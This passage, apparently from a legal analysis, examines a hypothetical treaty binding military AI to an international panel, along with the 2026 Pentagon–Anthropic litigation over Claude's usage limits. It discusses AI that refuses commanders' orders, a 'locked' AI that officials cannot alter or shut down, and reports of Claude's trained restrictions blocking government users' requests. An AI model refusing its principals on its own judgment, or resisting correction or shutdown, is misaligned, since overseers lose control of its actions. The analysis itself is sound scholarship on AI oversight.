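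The Justice Department adopted a looser one before the invasion of Iraq. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, an October 2002 opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, treated imminence as a matter of several factors, including how likely an attack was, whether that likelihood would grow, whether diplomacy was practical, and how much harm the attack could do. A President could plausibly defend the port strike on these terms, because the harm would be enormous and the chance to prevent it would soon pass.

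The UN Security Council has rejected a similar argument with American support. In June 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad and called it self-defense, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. A panel that followed this precedent would probably vote against the port strike, while an AI using the 2002 factors might help carry it out.

### Who decides what counts as self-defense?

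An exception for self-defense removes the worst constitutional problem, because if the AI will always help to repel an attack, the panel cannot stop the President from doing what he must do under the *Prize Cases*. But someone must decide when the exception applies. If the President decides, he can use it for the port strike, and the ruling version becomes the advice version with an added procedural step. If the panel decides, it can deny him the exception in an emergency, which brings back the constitutional problem.

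American precedent favors the President. Grier wrote that whether armed resistance was serious enough to treat as war "is a question to be decided by him", and that courts had to accept his decision. Kellogg took the same position toward other countries in his note.

Outside bodies have judged American claims of self-defense, but only afterward. In 1987 and 1988, the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after attacks on shipping that the United States blamed on Iran. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice found that self-defense did not justify the American attacks, although it rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds. Because such a judgment comes years later, it neither interferes with a President's response to an emergency nor protects anyone from a surprise attack.

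Copying Article 51 into the treaty would not make it match American law on war powers. Article 51 covers the defense of allies, but the President's power to fight for an ally without Congress is doubtful, and the War Powers Resolution mentions only attacks on the United States, its territories and its forces. The executive also claims some powers that the Charter does not allow. Barr's opinion relies on *Durand v. Hollins* (1860), which arose after an American warship bombarded Greytown, Nicaragua, in 1854 because a mob had attacked an American diplomat and local authorities refused to make amends. A merchant sued the ship's commander for his losses, and Justice Samuel Nelson ruled for the commander because protecting citizens abroad lay within the President's discretion. Few modern international lawyers would call the destruction of Greytown self-defense.

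A workable exception would therefore have to depend on facts that both a machine and a rival can check, such as a missile in flight or troops across a border. In those cases, the AI would help at once, and the President would have to report to the panel, as Article 51 already requires states to report to the Security Council. The panel could later rule on whether the AI may keep helping after the attack has ended. Claims about future attacks would go to the panel before the AI acted.

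The remaining case is the missile that crews are fueling on its launchpad, when warning messages suggest they will fire within the hour. Webster's test might permit a strike, but the panel would have no time to vote. A President could fairly say that the power to repel sudden attacks includes stopping one that is about to begin. Negotiators could let the President certify that an attack is imminent and have the AI obey for, say, 24 hours while the panel reviews the evidence. That would probably satisfy an American court, but it would also give a dishonest President 24 hours to destroy the port.

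## Civilian command and an AI that may refuse orders

Even with a generous exception for emergencies, the example treaty would sometimes cause an American military AI to refuse an order from the President. Some opponents would object to this on grounds of command authority, however rarely it happened and whoever had approved it.

In the United States, that power starts with Article II of the Constitution, which makes the President "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". Congress set the chain of command in 10 U.S.C. 162. Unless the President directs otherwise, orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the officers who lead the combatant commands, each responsible for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as cyber operations. Every order therefore traces back to an elected civilian. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most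 senior officer, gives advice but commands no forces.

An opponent of the treaty would argue that the President commands the armed forces, including the defense AI, and that outsiders partly command the AI if it puts a panel's ruling above his order. The opponent would add that the Constitution does not let outsiders share in command, so the arrangement is void whether a statute or a treaty created it.

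### How far Congress may regulate command

Nobody disputes that the President commands. But his orders have never been enough to make an act lawful when Congress has ruled it out.

In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The Secretary of the Navy, writing for President Adams, told captains to stop ships sailing from French ports as well. That December, Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship leaving a French port in the Caribbean, and her owners sued him. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages because the President's instructions could not "legalize an act" that was otherwise a trespass. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned toward excusing an officer who followed orders. He also thought the President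 might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated on them. Congress repaid Little in 1807.

The case is the best precedent the treaty's supporters have on command. If Congress forbade the defense AI to help with attacks that the panel had found unlawful, an AI that refused to help with the port strike would be obeying the statute, as Little should have done. An officer who forced it to help would be in Little's position, though modern immunity rules would probably protect him from damages.

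Congress's power over military command has a limit, though nobody knows exactly where it lies. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for four justices in *Ex parte Milligan*, accepted that Congress may pass any law needed to fight a war well, except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Justice Jackson was less sure of the exception, writing in his *Youngstown* opinion that Congress, through its power to make rules for the armed forces, might "to some unknown extent" impinge even on command functions.

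Congress tested the limit in 1867, when it distrusted President Andrew Johnson. It required him to send all military orders through the General of the Army, Ulysses Grant, and barred him from removing Grant without the Senate's approval. An officer who knowingly obeyed an order that had bypassed Grant could go to prison for two to twenty years. These provisions were part of a bill that funded the Army, so Johnson signed it under protest. Congress repealed the provisions in 1870. No court ruled on them, and few lawyers today would defend them.

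In a 2008 *Harvard Law Review* study, David Barron and Martin Lederman found that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the founding and that Presidents had rarely claimed a right to ignore such laws until the middle of the twentieth century. They still accepted that Congress may not put anyone except the President at the top of the military hierarchy. On their account, Congress can forbid the port strike and forbid the AI to help with it, but it cannot give the President a rival commander. The treaty's validity then depends on whether a panel that can block orders but not give them counts as a rival commander.

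### Equipment or subordinate?

Congress has long specified military equipment. In 1794 it set the number of guns on each of the Navy's first six frigates. From 1993 to 2003 it barred the government from research that could lead to new low-yield nuclear weapons, so the President could not order one developed. If a defense AI is equipment, Congress may decide what it can and cannot do.

Some military equipment can already prevent crews from carrying out orders. In June 1962 President Kennedy directed the Pentagon to fit locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a crew without the right code could not detonate one even if its own general ordered it to. Few people would say that these locks command the crews. But the codes come from the President and strengthen his control, which makes the locks an awkward precedent for a limit on military AI that he cannot lift.

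A defense AI also does more than a lock, because it reads an order, weighs the facts and applies a legal standard, work that the military otherwise gives to planners and lawyers. The law still treats it as a thing. It takes no oath, and a court-martial cannot try it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, puts responsibility on people and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

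The directive is meant to stop a machine from attacking without enough human judgment, and an AI cannot break that rule by declining to attack. An opponent of the treaty could still cite the directive, because a commander whose AI refuses to help with a strike he has decided is right might reasonably say that the machine has overridden his judgment. But the directive is Pentagon policy, so the Secretary of Defense could amend it to accommodate the treaty without asking Congress.

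Opponents of the treaty have some trouble deciding whether the AI is a subordinate or equipment. Their charge of foreign command treats it as a subordinate, since only something that takes orders can be commanded, but subordinates sometimes have to refuse orders. If the AI is just equipment, nobody commands it in the legal sense, and Congress has broad power over it. Opponents can fairly reply that, whatever the AI's legal classification, whoever controls an army's equipment controls much of what the army can do in practice. That reply grows stronger as the forces come to rely on the AI.

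### When soldiers must refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and must refuse plainly criminal ones. In March 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He said his captain had ordered the killings. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, ruling that anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unresisting captives was illegal. The duty to refuse does not weaken civilian command, because no President has authority to order a murder.

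The AI company Anthropic uses this comparison in the constitution it published in January 2026 to shape the values of its model Claude. The document likens an AI that rejects an illegitimate request to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the constitution covers the company's general-access models but not those it supplies to the military.

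The comparison gives the treaty limited support, because a soldier's duty to disobey covers crimes in war but not the decision to go to war. Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army Reserve doctor, left her unit rather than deploy to the Gulf in 1991, and defended herself partly by arguing that the war was illegal. The highest military court ruled against her in 1995. It held that the duty to disobey applies to acts that are criminal beyond rational doubt, and not to the government's choice to wage war. International law draws a similar line. It treats aggression as a crime of leaders and does not require a private to judge whether an invasion is self-defense.

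The port strike does not meet that standard for refusal. Five jurists studied the evidence and split three to two, so the answer was far from obvious. An AI that refused because of their vote would be doing something an American soldier may not do.

Michael New, an Army medic, made a similar refusal in October 1995, when he would not put on a United Nations cap and badge for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He argued that he had sworn allegiance to the United States and had never agreed to serve the UN. A court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest military court upheld it in 2001 without deciding whether the deployment was legal, which it regarded as a question for the political branches. Although New wanted to keep foreigners out of the chain of command and the treaty's AI would refuse orders because of a foreign body, military law does not let a subordinate refuse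 in either case based on its own view of who may send troops where.

The treaty's supporters should therefore rely on Captain Little's case rather than Calley's. An act of Congress could justify an AI's refusal to carry out the port strike, but conscience or the duty of soldiers could not. Without a statute, the only justification would be that some President had approved the AI's design.

### Refusing an order and giving one

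The panel can stop the AI from helping with the port strike, but it cannot move a ship, choose a target or send anyone into battle. The executive branch has long considered a much larger foreign role compatible with presidential command.

In May 1994 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25, which set his policy on peacekeeping. It separated command from operational control. Command is the authority to issue orders on every aspect of military operations and administration, and under the directive the President "retains and will never relinquish" it. Operational control is a narrower power, which he may lend to a foreign UN commander for a particular mission. That commander could assign tasks to American units within the area and mission the President had agreed to, but could not change the mission, split up the units or discipline their members. American officers could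 still communicate directly with Washington and would report any order they considered illegal or outside the mission. The President could withdraw the troops at any time.

The idea dates back at least to April 1918, when the Allies gave the French general Ferdinand Foch strategic direction of their armies on the Western Front, including the American one. Each national commander kept the right to appeal to his own government if he thought an order from Foch endangered his troops.

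Many members of Congress disliked Clinton's directive. A bill introduced in 1996, H.R. 3308, would have cut off money for any American forces placed under UN operational or tactical control unless the President first certified certain matters to Congress. In May 1996 Walter Dellinger, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the bill was unconstitutional. He reasoned that deciding who has operational control over American forces is a military judgment that belongs to the commander in chief, and that Congress could not take it from him by putting conditions on funding.

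Dellinger's opinion held that Congress may not forbid a President to put American troops under foreign control, though people sometimes cite it as proof that foreigners may control them. The opinion strongly supports a President who wants to bind the defense AI to the panel, since a foreign general who assigns tasks to American infantry has much more power than jurists who can only object. But it weighs against a Congress that wants to bind a President against his will, and a later head of the office could use the same reasoning to argue that Congress may not pick the panel for him either. *Little* and *Youngstown* support the opposite answer, at least for a statute that forbids a kind of attack and uses the panel's ruling as its trigger. No court has decided which answer is right.

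The United States has also given a foreign government a veto over particular American weapons. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 Thor nuclear missiles with American warheads. British crews operated the missiles, an American officer held the key that armed each warhead, and a launch needed both governments to agree. Britain's veto was not seen as giving it command of the US Air Force. The United States accepted the arrangement in an exchange of notes with Britain, could withdraw its warheads, and had many others.

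A veto can turn into command if it becomes detailed enough. Suppose the panel approved the port strike on the condition that the Navy use a smaller warhead and wait until the dockworkers had gone home. Those conditions might be humane, but jurists would be choosing the weapon and the hour, which is surely what Chase meant by the conduct of campaigns. A panel that voted on every target in a long war would also be running a good part of it. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France blocked several. American commanders complained, but they also kept stealth bombers and cruise missiles outside the allied process, under purely American orders. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting the panel rule only once per operation, and only on whether the attack is lawful, and by barring it from attaching conditions.

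### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

In 2026, American courts dealt with a similar complaint about command, but against a company instead of a foreign panel. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

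On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but demanded that it accept all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He then designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

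On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), examining the claim about command more closely than the politicians had. A memorandum by Pentagon official Emil Michael alleged that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on the decision chain. The limits were also purely contractual. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see how officials used it.

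The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company due process. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, so it can decline an AI with limits it doesn't want. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complained that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of vital AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

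The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took that uncertainty more seriously. On September 25 it ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case arose under a 2018 federal purchasing law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin's order gives a milder account of one such episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

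Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Katsas assumed Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why. He was also unmoved by the company's inability to access a deployed model, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On free speech, he concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic turned down a contract term, not because of its opinions.

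Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she therefore did not need to reach the First Amendment claim. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) finds support for a narrower reading in the law's legislative history.

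On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

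Both cases concerned limits that a private company wanted and the government rejected. Neither court had to consider a limit the government had accepted for itself, so any conclusion about the example treaty drawn from these cases is an inference.

With that caution, the litigation gives little support to the claim that the Constitution forbids a President to accept a limited AI. The Pentagon had run Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and had given the company a high security clearance while they applied. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to stop, but it did not hold that the Pentagon should never have started. Hegseth's complaint about a veto is also weaker against a treaty. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and nobody in government had approved their policy as law, while a President and two-thirds of the Senate would have approved the panel's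 role. From the other side of the debate, Abiri similarly thinks that whether AI should pick bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on the courage of one chief executive.

Katsas's fear of sudden failure applies here too, especially if the treaty binds the AI to a panel's rulings rather than to a fixed text. Officers can test in advance how an AI applies a fixed text, but not how five jurists will vote next year, so an AI bound by rulings is more likely to surprise them in the middle of an operation. The panel could reduce this problem by ruling before an operation begins, except in emergencies where the AI must be free to help before the panel rules.

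Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, "any person" who shapes a product so that it withholds its function is a supply chain risk. A later Secretary hostile to the treaty might try to apply that label to a model built to obey the panel. The argument would be strained, because the Pentagon itself had ordered the design, and Congress could rule it out with a sentence in the implementing statute.

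Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy would not always rule out an AI that refuses orders. If Congress had made the panel's rulings binding, the port strike would not be a lawful use, and an AI that declined to help would comply with the policy. If the rulings had no force in domestic law, the executive's lawyers could call the strike lawful, and the same refusal would violate the policy. In either case, a Secretary could withdraw the policy with a memorandum.

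### A machine that no American official can change

Under the other versions of the treaty, American officials can always stop complying, even if doing so would break a promise to other countries. A locked AI would keep refusing orders the panel hasn't approved, even after a repeal, because the panel's consent would be a technical requirement, perhaps a cryptographic key on a server in another country.

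Lawyers have had little reason to think about laws that keep working after their repeal, and the nearest cases involve government promises. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the government had promised favorable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later changed the rules. The Supreme Court made the government pay for breaking the promise, but it did not treat the promise as a bar to the new law. The lock, by contrast, would leave Congress with the formal power to change the law but no way to put the change into effect.

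Supporters of the lock can answer that governments often do irreversible things. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, and no later President can bring them back. It promised the Panama Canal to Panama in a 1977 treaty and handed it over in 1999. Sixty members of the House sued to stop the transfer, arguing that only Congress as a whole can dispose of federal property, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978). Supporters can argue that if the President and the Senate can transfer a canal, and the government can destroy its own weapons, it should also be able to keep a weapon that works only for defense.

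That argument shows that permanence alone does not make the lock unconstitutional. But the United States no longer has the destroyed shells or the Canal to command, while a locked AI still plans operations and guides missiles for American forces, on terms that only the panel can alter. This looks much more like the rival commander that Barron and Lederman thought Congress could not create. It would be a worse intrusion than the law of 1867, because that law still sent Johnson's orders through an American general, and Congress was later able to repeal it.

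The lock could also cause trouble unrelated to aggression. During a lawful defensive war, for example, the AI might start to mistake fishing boats for missile launchers. American engineers might find the fault in an afternoon but need the panel's consent to install the repair when two of its members are unreachable. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Blycha and colleagues argue similarly from negligence law that a responsible public official could not authorize an AI agent without some means of revoking its authority, because such agents can act unpredictably and do great harm.

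The arrangement's constitutionality therefore depends largely on whether American officials can turn the locked AI off. If the President can retire it at any time and use other weapons, the lock limits only one tool. He still commands all his forces, and the arrangement resembles partial disarmament, which Congress or a treaty may impose. If he can neither alter the AI nor take it out of service, a foreign body controls a working part of his forces, which the Constitution would prohibit.

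The more likely case lies between these, with officials allowed to switch the AI off but too dependent on it to do so. The fight with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it might take to stop using one. Hegseth's department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Abiri reports that Claude went on processing targets in the war with Iran after Trump's ban, because the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to take it out at once. A President might have the legal right to drop a locked AI immediately but no usable replacement for months. Judges would be reluctant to measure such dependence, so the executive's lawyers would probably decide the point themselves, and could be expected to side with the President.

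Negotiators could write a treaty that avoids most of these problems. Any change to the AI could require both the panel's consent and an American official's, while the President kept an unconditional right to shut the system down. The treaty could require the Pentagon to keep a simpler, unlocked system in reserve for defense, and to let its engineers make urgent safety repairs that the panel reviews afterward. The lock could also expire every four years unless the President and Congress renewed it, so that no administration would be bound for long by a lock it had not accepted.

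A rival would get less from this than from a permanent lock, but it would still get the protection that matters most to a country afraid of a surprise attack. The United States could not secretly retrain its AI the night before an attack. A President set on the port strike would have to switch the AI off, which a panel would notice at once, and then plan the attack with slower tools while the other country moved its ships.

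## Article 2(7) and the claim that defense AI is a domestic matter

The objections so far come from the US Constitution. Any government can also object under international law, arguing that its weapons are a domestic matter and that Article 2(7) of the UN Charter protects them from outside control.

### The text of Article 2(7)

Article 2(7) is in Chapter I of the United Nations Charter, which sets out the organization's purposes and principles. Under the article, nothing in the Charter allows the organization to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" or requires members "to submit such matters to settlement under the present Charter". However, this principle "shall not prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII".

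Article 2(7) restrains the United Nations and its organs, such as the General Assembly and the Security Council. It does not mention other states, or bodies that states create by separate treaties. A separate customary rule forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that American support for the Contras in Nicaragua broke it. But that rule covers only coercive intervention, and a panel that the United States had freely agreed to obey would not be coercing it.

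"Intervene" has no agreed definition. Some lawyers limit it to dictatorial interference. South Africa took a much broader view in 1946, when India complained to the General Assembly about the treatment of Indians in South Africa, and said the Assembly had no right to interfere in a domestic matter. The Assembly debated the complaint anyway and passed a resolution. The 1955 edition of the UN's Repertory of Practice, which records how UN organs have applied each article of the Charter, has about a hundred pages on Article 2(7). Governments kept raising the objection, and UN organs usually went ahead without settling what "intervene" meant.

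Domestic jurisdiction covers the matters that international law leaves to each state alone. Standard examples are a state's form of government and its tax rates. *Domaine Réservé* (Ziegler, 2013) uses the French term for this "reserved domain."

Chapter VII lets the Security Council respond to threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression with measures ranging from economic sanctions to military force. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia persuaded the other delegations to limit the exception in Article 2(7) to enforcement measures. The Council therefore cannot rely on the exception to recommend how a state should settle a domestic question.

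### The objection step by step

An opponent of the example treaty could argue as follows:

1. How a state equips its armed forces is essentially a domestic matter.
2. A defense AI is military equipment.
3. A panel that decides what the AI may do is intervening in that matter.
4. Article 2(7) protects such matters from intervention by outside bodies.
5. The panel therefore may not decide, even if the state has agreed to let it.

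This argument fails on the Charter's wording because the example panel is not a UN organ and would hear cases under the example treaty, not "under the present Charter". The opponent can still say that Article 2(7) reflects a deeper principle that a state cannot sign away matters that belong to it by nature. Two 1923 decisions of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, count heavily against that principle.

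### How a promise shrinks domestic jurisdiction

In November 1921, decrees in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco, both French protectorates, gave French nationality to many people born there who had a foreign parent also born there. Some of them were British subjects. Britain protested and asked for arbitration. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused, partly because he thought nationality was too closely connected with the constitution of a state to be a purely legal question.

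Britain then took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France relied on Article 15(8) of the League's Covenant, the forerunner of Article 2(7). Article 15(8) barred the Council from making recommendations on a matter that international law left "solely" to one state. The two governments agreed to ask the judges whether the dispute concerned such a matter.

In *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a dispute between Britain and France over nationality in Tunis and Morocco was not solely a domestic matter. It called the limits of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that "depends upon the development of international relations". Each state could in principle decide nationality for itself, but promises to other states restricted that freedom, and a dispute about those promises was international. Britain relied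 on treaties with Morocco from 1856 and Tunis from 1875 that had given its subjects a special legal status there. France replied that the treaties had lapsed because conditions had changed. Resolving that disagreement required international law, so the dispute was not within France's exclusive jurisdiction.

The judges also said that a state cannot turn another state's internal affairs into an international dispute just by mentioning a treaty. Its legal grounds must appear, on a provisional view, relevant to the case. The judges did not decide whether France had been entitled to issue the decrees, since a state whose argument about domestic jurisdiction fails can still win the dispute.

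By this reasoning, if the United States had joined no relevant treaty, it alone would decide how to train its defense AI. Once it joined the example treaty, a complaint about that training would concern a promise to the other parties. Only they would gain the right to complain, because a promise limits a state's domestic jurisdiction only toward those entitled to rely on it. A country outside the treaty could protest under Article 2(4) if American missiles hit its port, but it could not demand that the Pentagon train its AI differently.

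The opponent can also argue from the Charter's wording. Its drafters replaced the Covenant's "solely" with "essentially" and dropped the reference to international law. A state might therefore admit that a treaty binds it on some matter and still insist that the matter is essentially domestic. According to *Plea of Domestic Jurisdiction before Courts and Political UN Organs* (1968), the Belgian delegate took this view at San Francisco, but the United Nations took the opposite approach in practice from the beginning.

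The ICJ rejected the argument too. Several Western governments had accused Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania of violating the human rights clauses of their 1947 peace treaties, and the General Assembly asked the ICJ about the treaties' procedure for settling disputes. In 1950 the court advised that interpreting a treaty is not an essentially domestic question. The three governments still blocked the procedure by refusing to appoint their members of the commissions that would have heard the disputes. The example treaty would therefore need a way to fill a seat that a party had left empty.

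### Can a state sign away its freedom in wartime?

An opponent might accept this reasoning for nationality but argue that war is different, because a state cannot give up in advance rights its survival may depend on. Germany made nearly the same argument in 1923.

On March 21, 1921, the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal authorities turned it away because Poland and Russia had not yet made a final peace, and Germany's neutrality orders banned the transit of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The ship lost thirteen days waiting and detouring around Denmark, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany.

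In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that neutrality in wartime was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it neither could nor intended to renounce in advance. The majority disagreed, reasoning that a treaty obliging a state to do or not do something restricts how the state may use its sovereignty but does not mean the state has abandoned it. The majority wrote that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty."

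The case is a close precedent because it concerned arms, a war and a state's freedom to choose its role in that war. The treaty also let Germany close the canal to its enemies, much as the example treaty would let the AI help repel an attack.

A critic could reply that the victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany. That objection carries more weight in modern law, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A state could therefore disown limits on its defense AI that it accepted under an unlawful threat of force, but not limits it accepted because its rival accepted the same ones.

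Another difference is that Germany had promised something fairly definite, to keep a canal open, while the example treaty's ruling version requires a state to respect decisions that nobody has made yet. This does not make the promise invalid, since states accept such duties whenever they agree to let a court decide their future disputes, but it does affect how the panel should read its own powers. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly if its meaning is in doubt, but not in a way that contradicts its plain terms. If the treaty left it unclear whether the panel could rule on cyber attacks, for example, the panel should probably decide that it could not.

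The judgment also discussed the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted partial restrictions on their sovereignty that were meant to be permanent. International law therefore has no general rule against permanent commitments. The lock may be unconstitutional in the United States, but being hard to undo does not by itself make it a violation of international law.

A government can also make a valid international promise that its own constitution forbids. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on this ground only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. In a dispute with Cameroon, Nigeria argued that its head of state had signed a 1975 declaration on their sea boundary without the approval that Nigeria's constitution required. The ICJ rejected the argument in 2002, partly because states have no duty to keep track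 of their neighbors' constitutional law. If American lawyers still disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed the ruling version, the United States could hardly call the violation manifest, and it might remain bound by a treaty that its own courts would not let it carry out.

### The ICJ on armaments

The best authority for opponents of binding defense AI to foreign bodies is a paragraph in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The court refused to consider whether the build-up was excessive. It held that international law limits the level of a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state without exception.

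The ICJ's paragraph strongly supports the claim that weapons are a domestic matter. It is about the level of armaments, but the same reasoning should cover their design, since a state that may decide how many missiles to build may surely decide what software guides them. If the United States has not agreed to limit its military AI, other states, alone or together, cannot declare that AI too powerful and impose a limit. But the ICJ made an exception for limits that a state accepts, and the United States would have accepted the limits in the example treaty.

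The judgment also distinguishes having weapons from using them. Nicaragua and the United States could both build up their armies as they liked, but the ICJ still found that the United States had acted unlawfully by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacking ports and oil installations.

An AI in a Virginia data center that schedules repairs for the Navy is a domestic matter. When the same AI helps plan a strike on a foreign port, Article 2(4) applies, which the United States accepted in 1945. Using American software doesn't make the strike domestic, any more than using an American missile does.

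This does not fully answer the objection. Article 2(4) forbids the unlawful attack, but it does not oblige any state to build software that refuses to take part. A duty to design the AI that way would be new, as would any duty to let inspectors check the design, and both would need the state's consent.

Governments also sometimes call a war domestic. In July 1947 the Netherlands sent troops against the Republic of Indonesia, which had declared independence two years earlier, and called the campaign a police action in its own territory. The Dutch told the Security Council that the matter was within their domestic jurisdiction, but the Council still called for a ceasefire on August 1. Negotiators should expect the same claim about defense AI. The treaty could cover attacks on any territory that another government peacefully controls, so that an attacker could not exempt its AI by first claiming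 the land as its own.

### Who decides whether a matter is domestic?

Article 2(7) does not specify who decides whether a matter is domestic. In practice, UN organs have decided for themselves. Some governments have tried to retain the decision by using a self-judging reservation, a condition that lets a state determine whether its own exception applies.

The best-known example is American. A state may declare in advance that it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over a wide range of disputes with other states that have done the same. On August 1, 1946, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported a resolution approving such a declaration, according to an article by LeGro, an American infantry colonel. The committee's draft excluded matters essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States. Senator Tom Connally of Texas persuaded the Senate to add eight words, "as determined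 by the United States of America". President Truman's declaration included them, so the United States could stop a case by announcing that it concerned a domestic matter.

France had a similar reservation, and in 1957 it lost a case because of it. Norway and two of its banks had sold bonds in France and elsewhere between 1885 and 1909, and France believed that the bonds promised payment in gold. Norway had stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold, but French bondholders wanted the full gold value, and France sued in 1955. France's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction excluded matters that were essentially national "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway had made no such reservation, but each state had accepted jurisdiction only on condition of reciprocity, so Norway invoked France's reservation and declared the bonds a national matter.

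In *Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction. The Court has jurisdiction only where the two states' declarations accepting it overlap, so France's narrower declaration set the limit for both countries. The Court did not decide whether France's self-judging reservation was valid, because neither country had questioned it.

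The British judge did question it, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957). Lauterpacht agreed that the case could not go ahead, but only because he thought the entire French declaration was void. The ICJ's statute gives the judges the power to settle disputes about their own jurisdiction, but the French wording gave that power to the defendant. He also argued that a government which alone decides whether it has an obligation has not undertaken one, and has only made "a declaration of a political principle and purpose".

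The American reservation, Connally's, backfired in a case about military force. In July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner that had strayed over the border, killing all 58 people aboard, several of them American. The United States sued Bulgaria at the ICJ. Bulgaria invoked the same reservation and determined that the matter was within its own domestic jurisdiction. The United States dropped the case in 1960.

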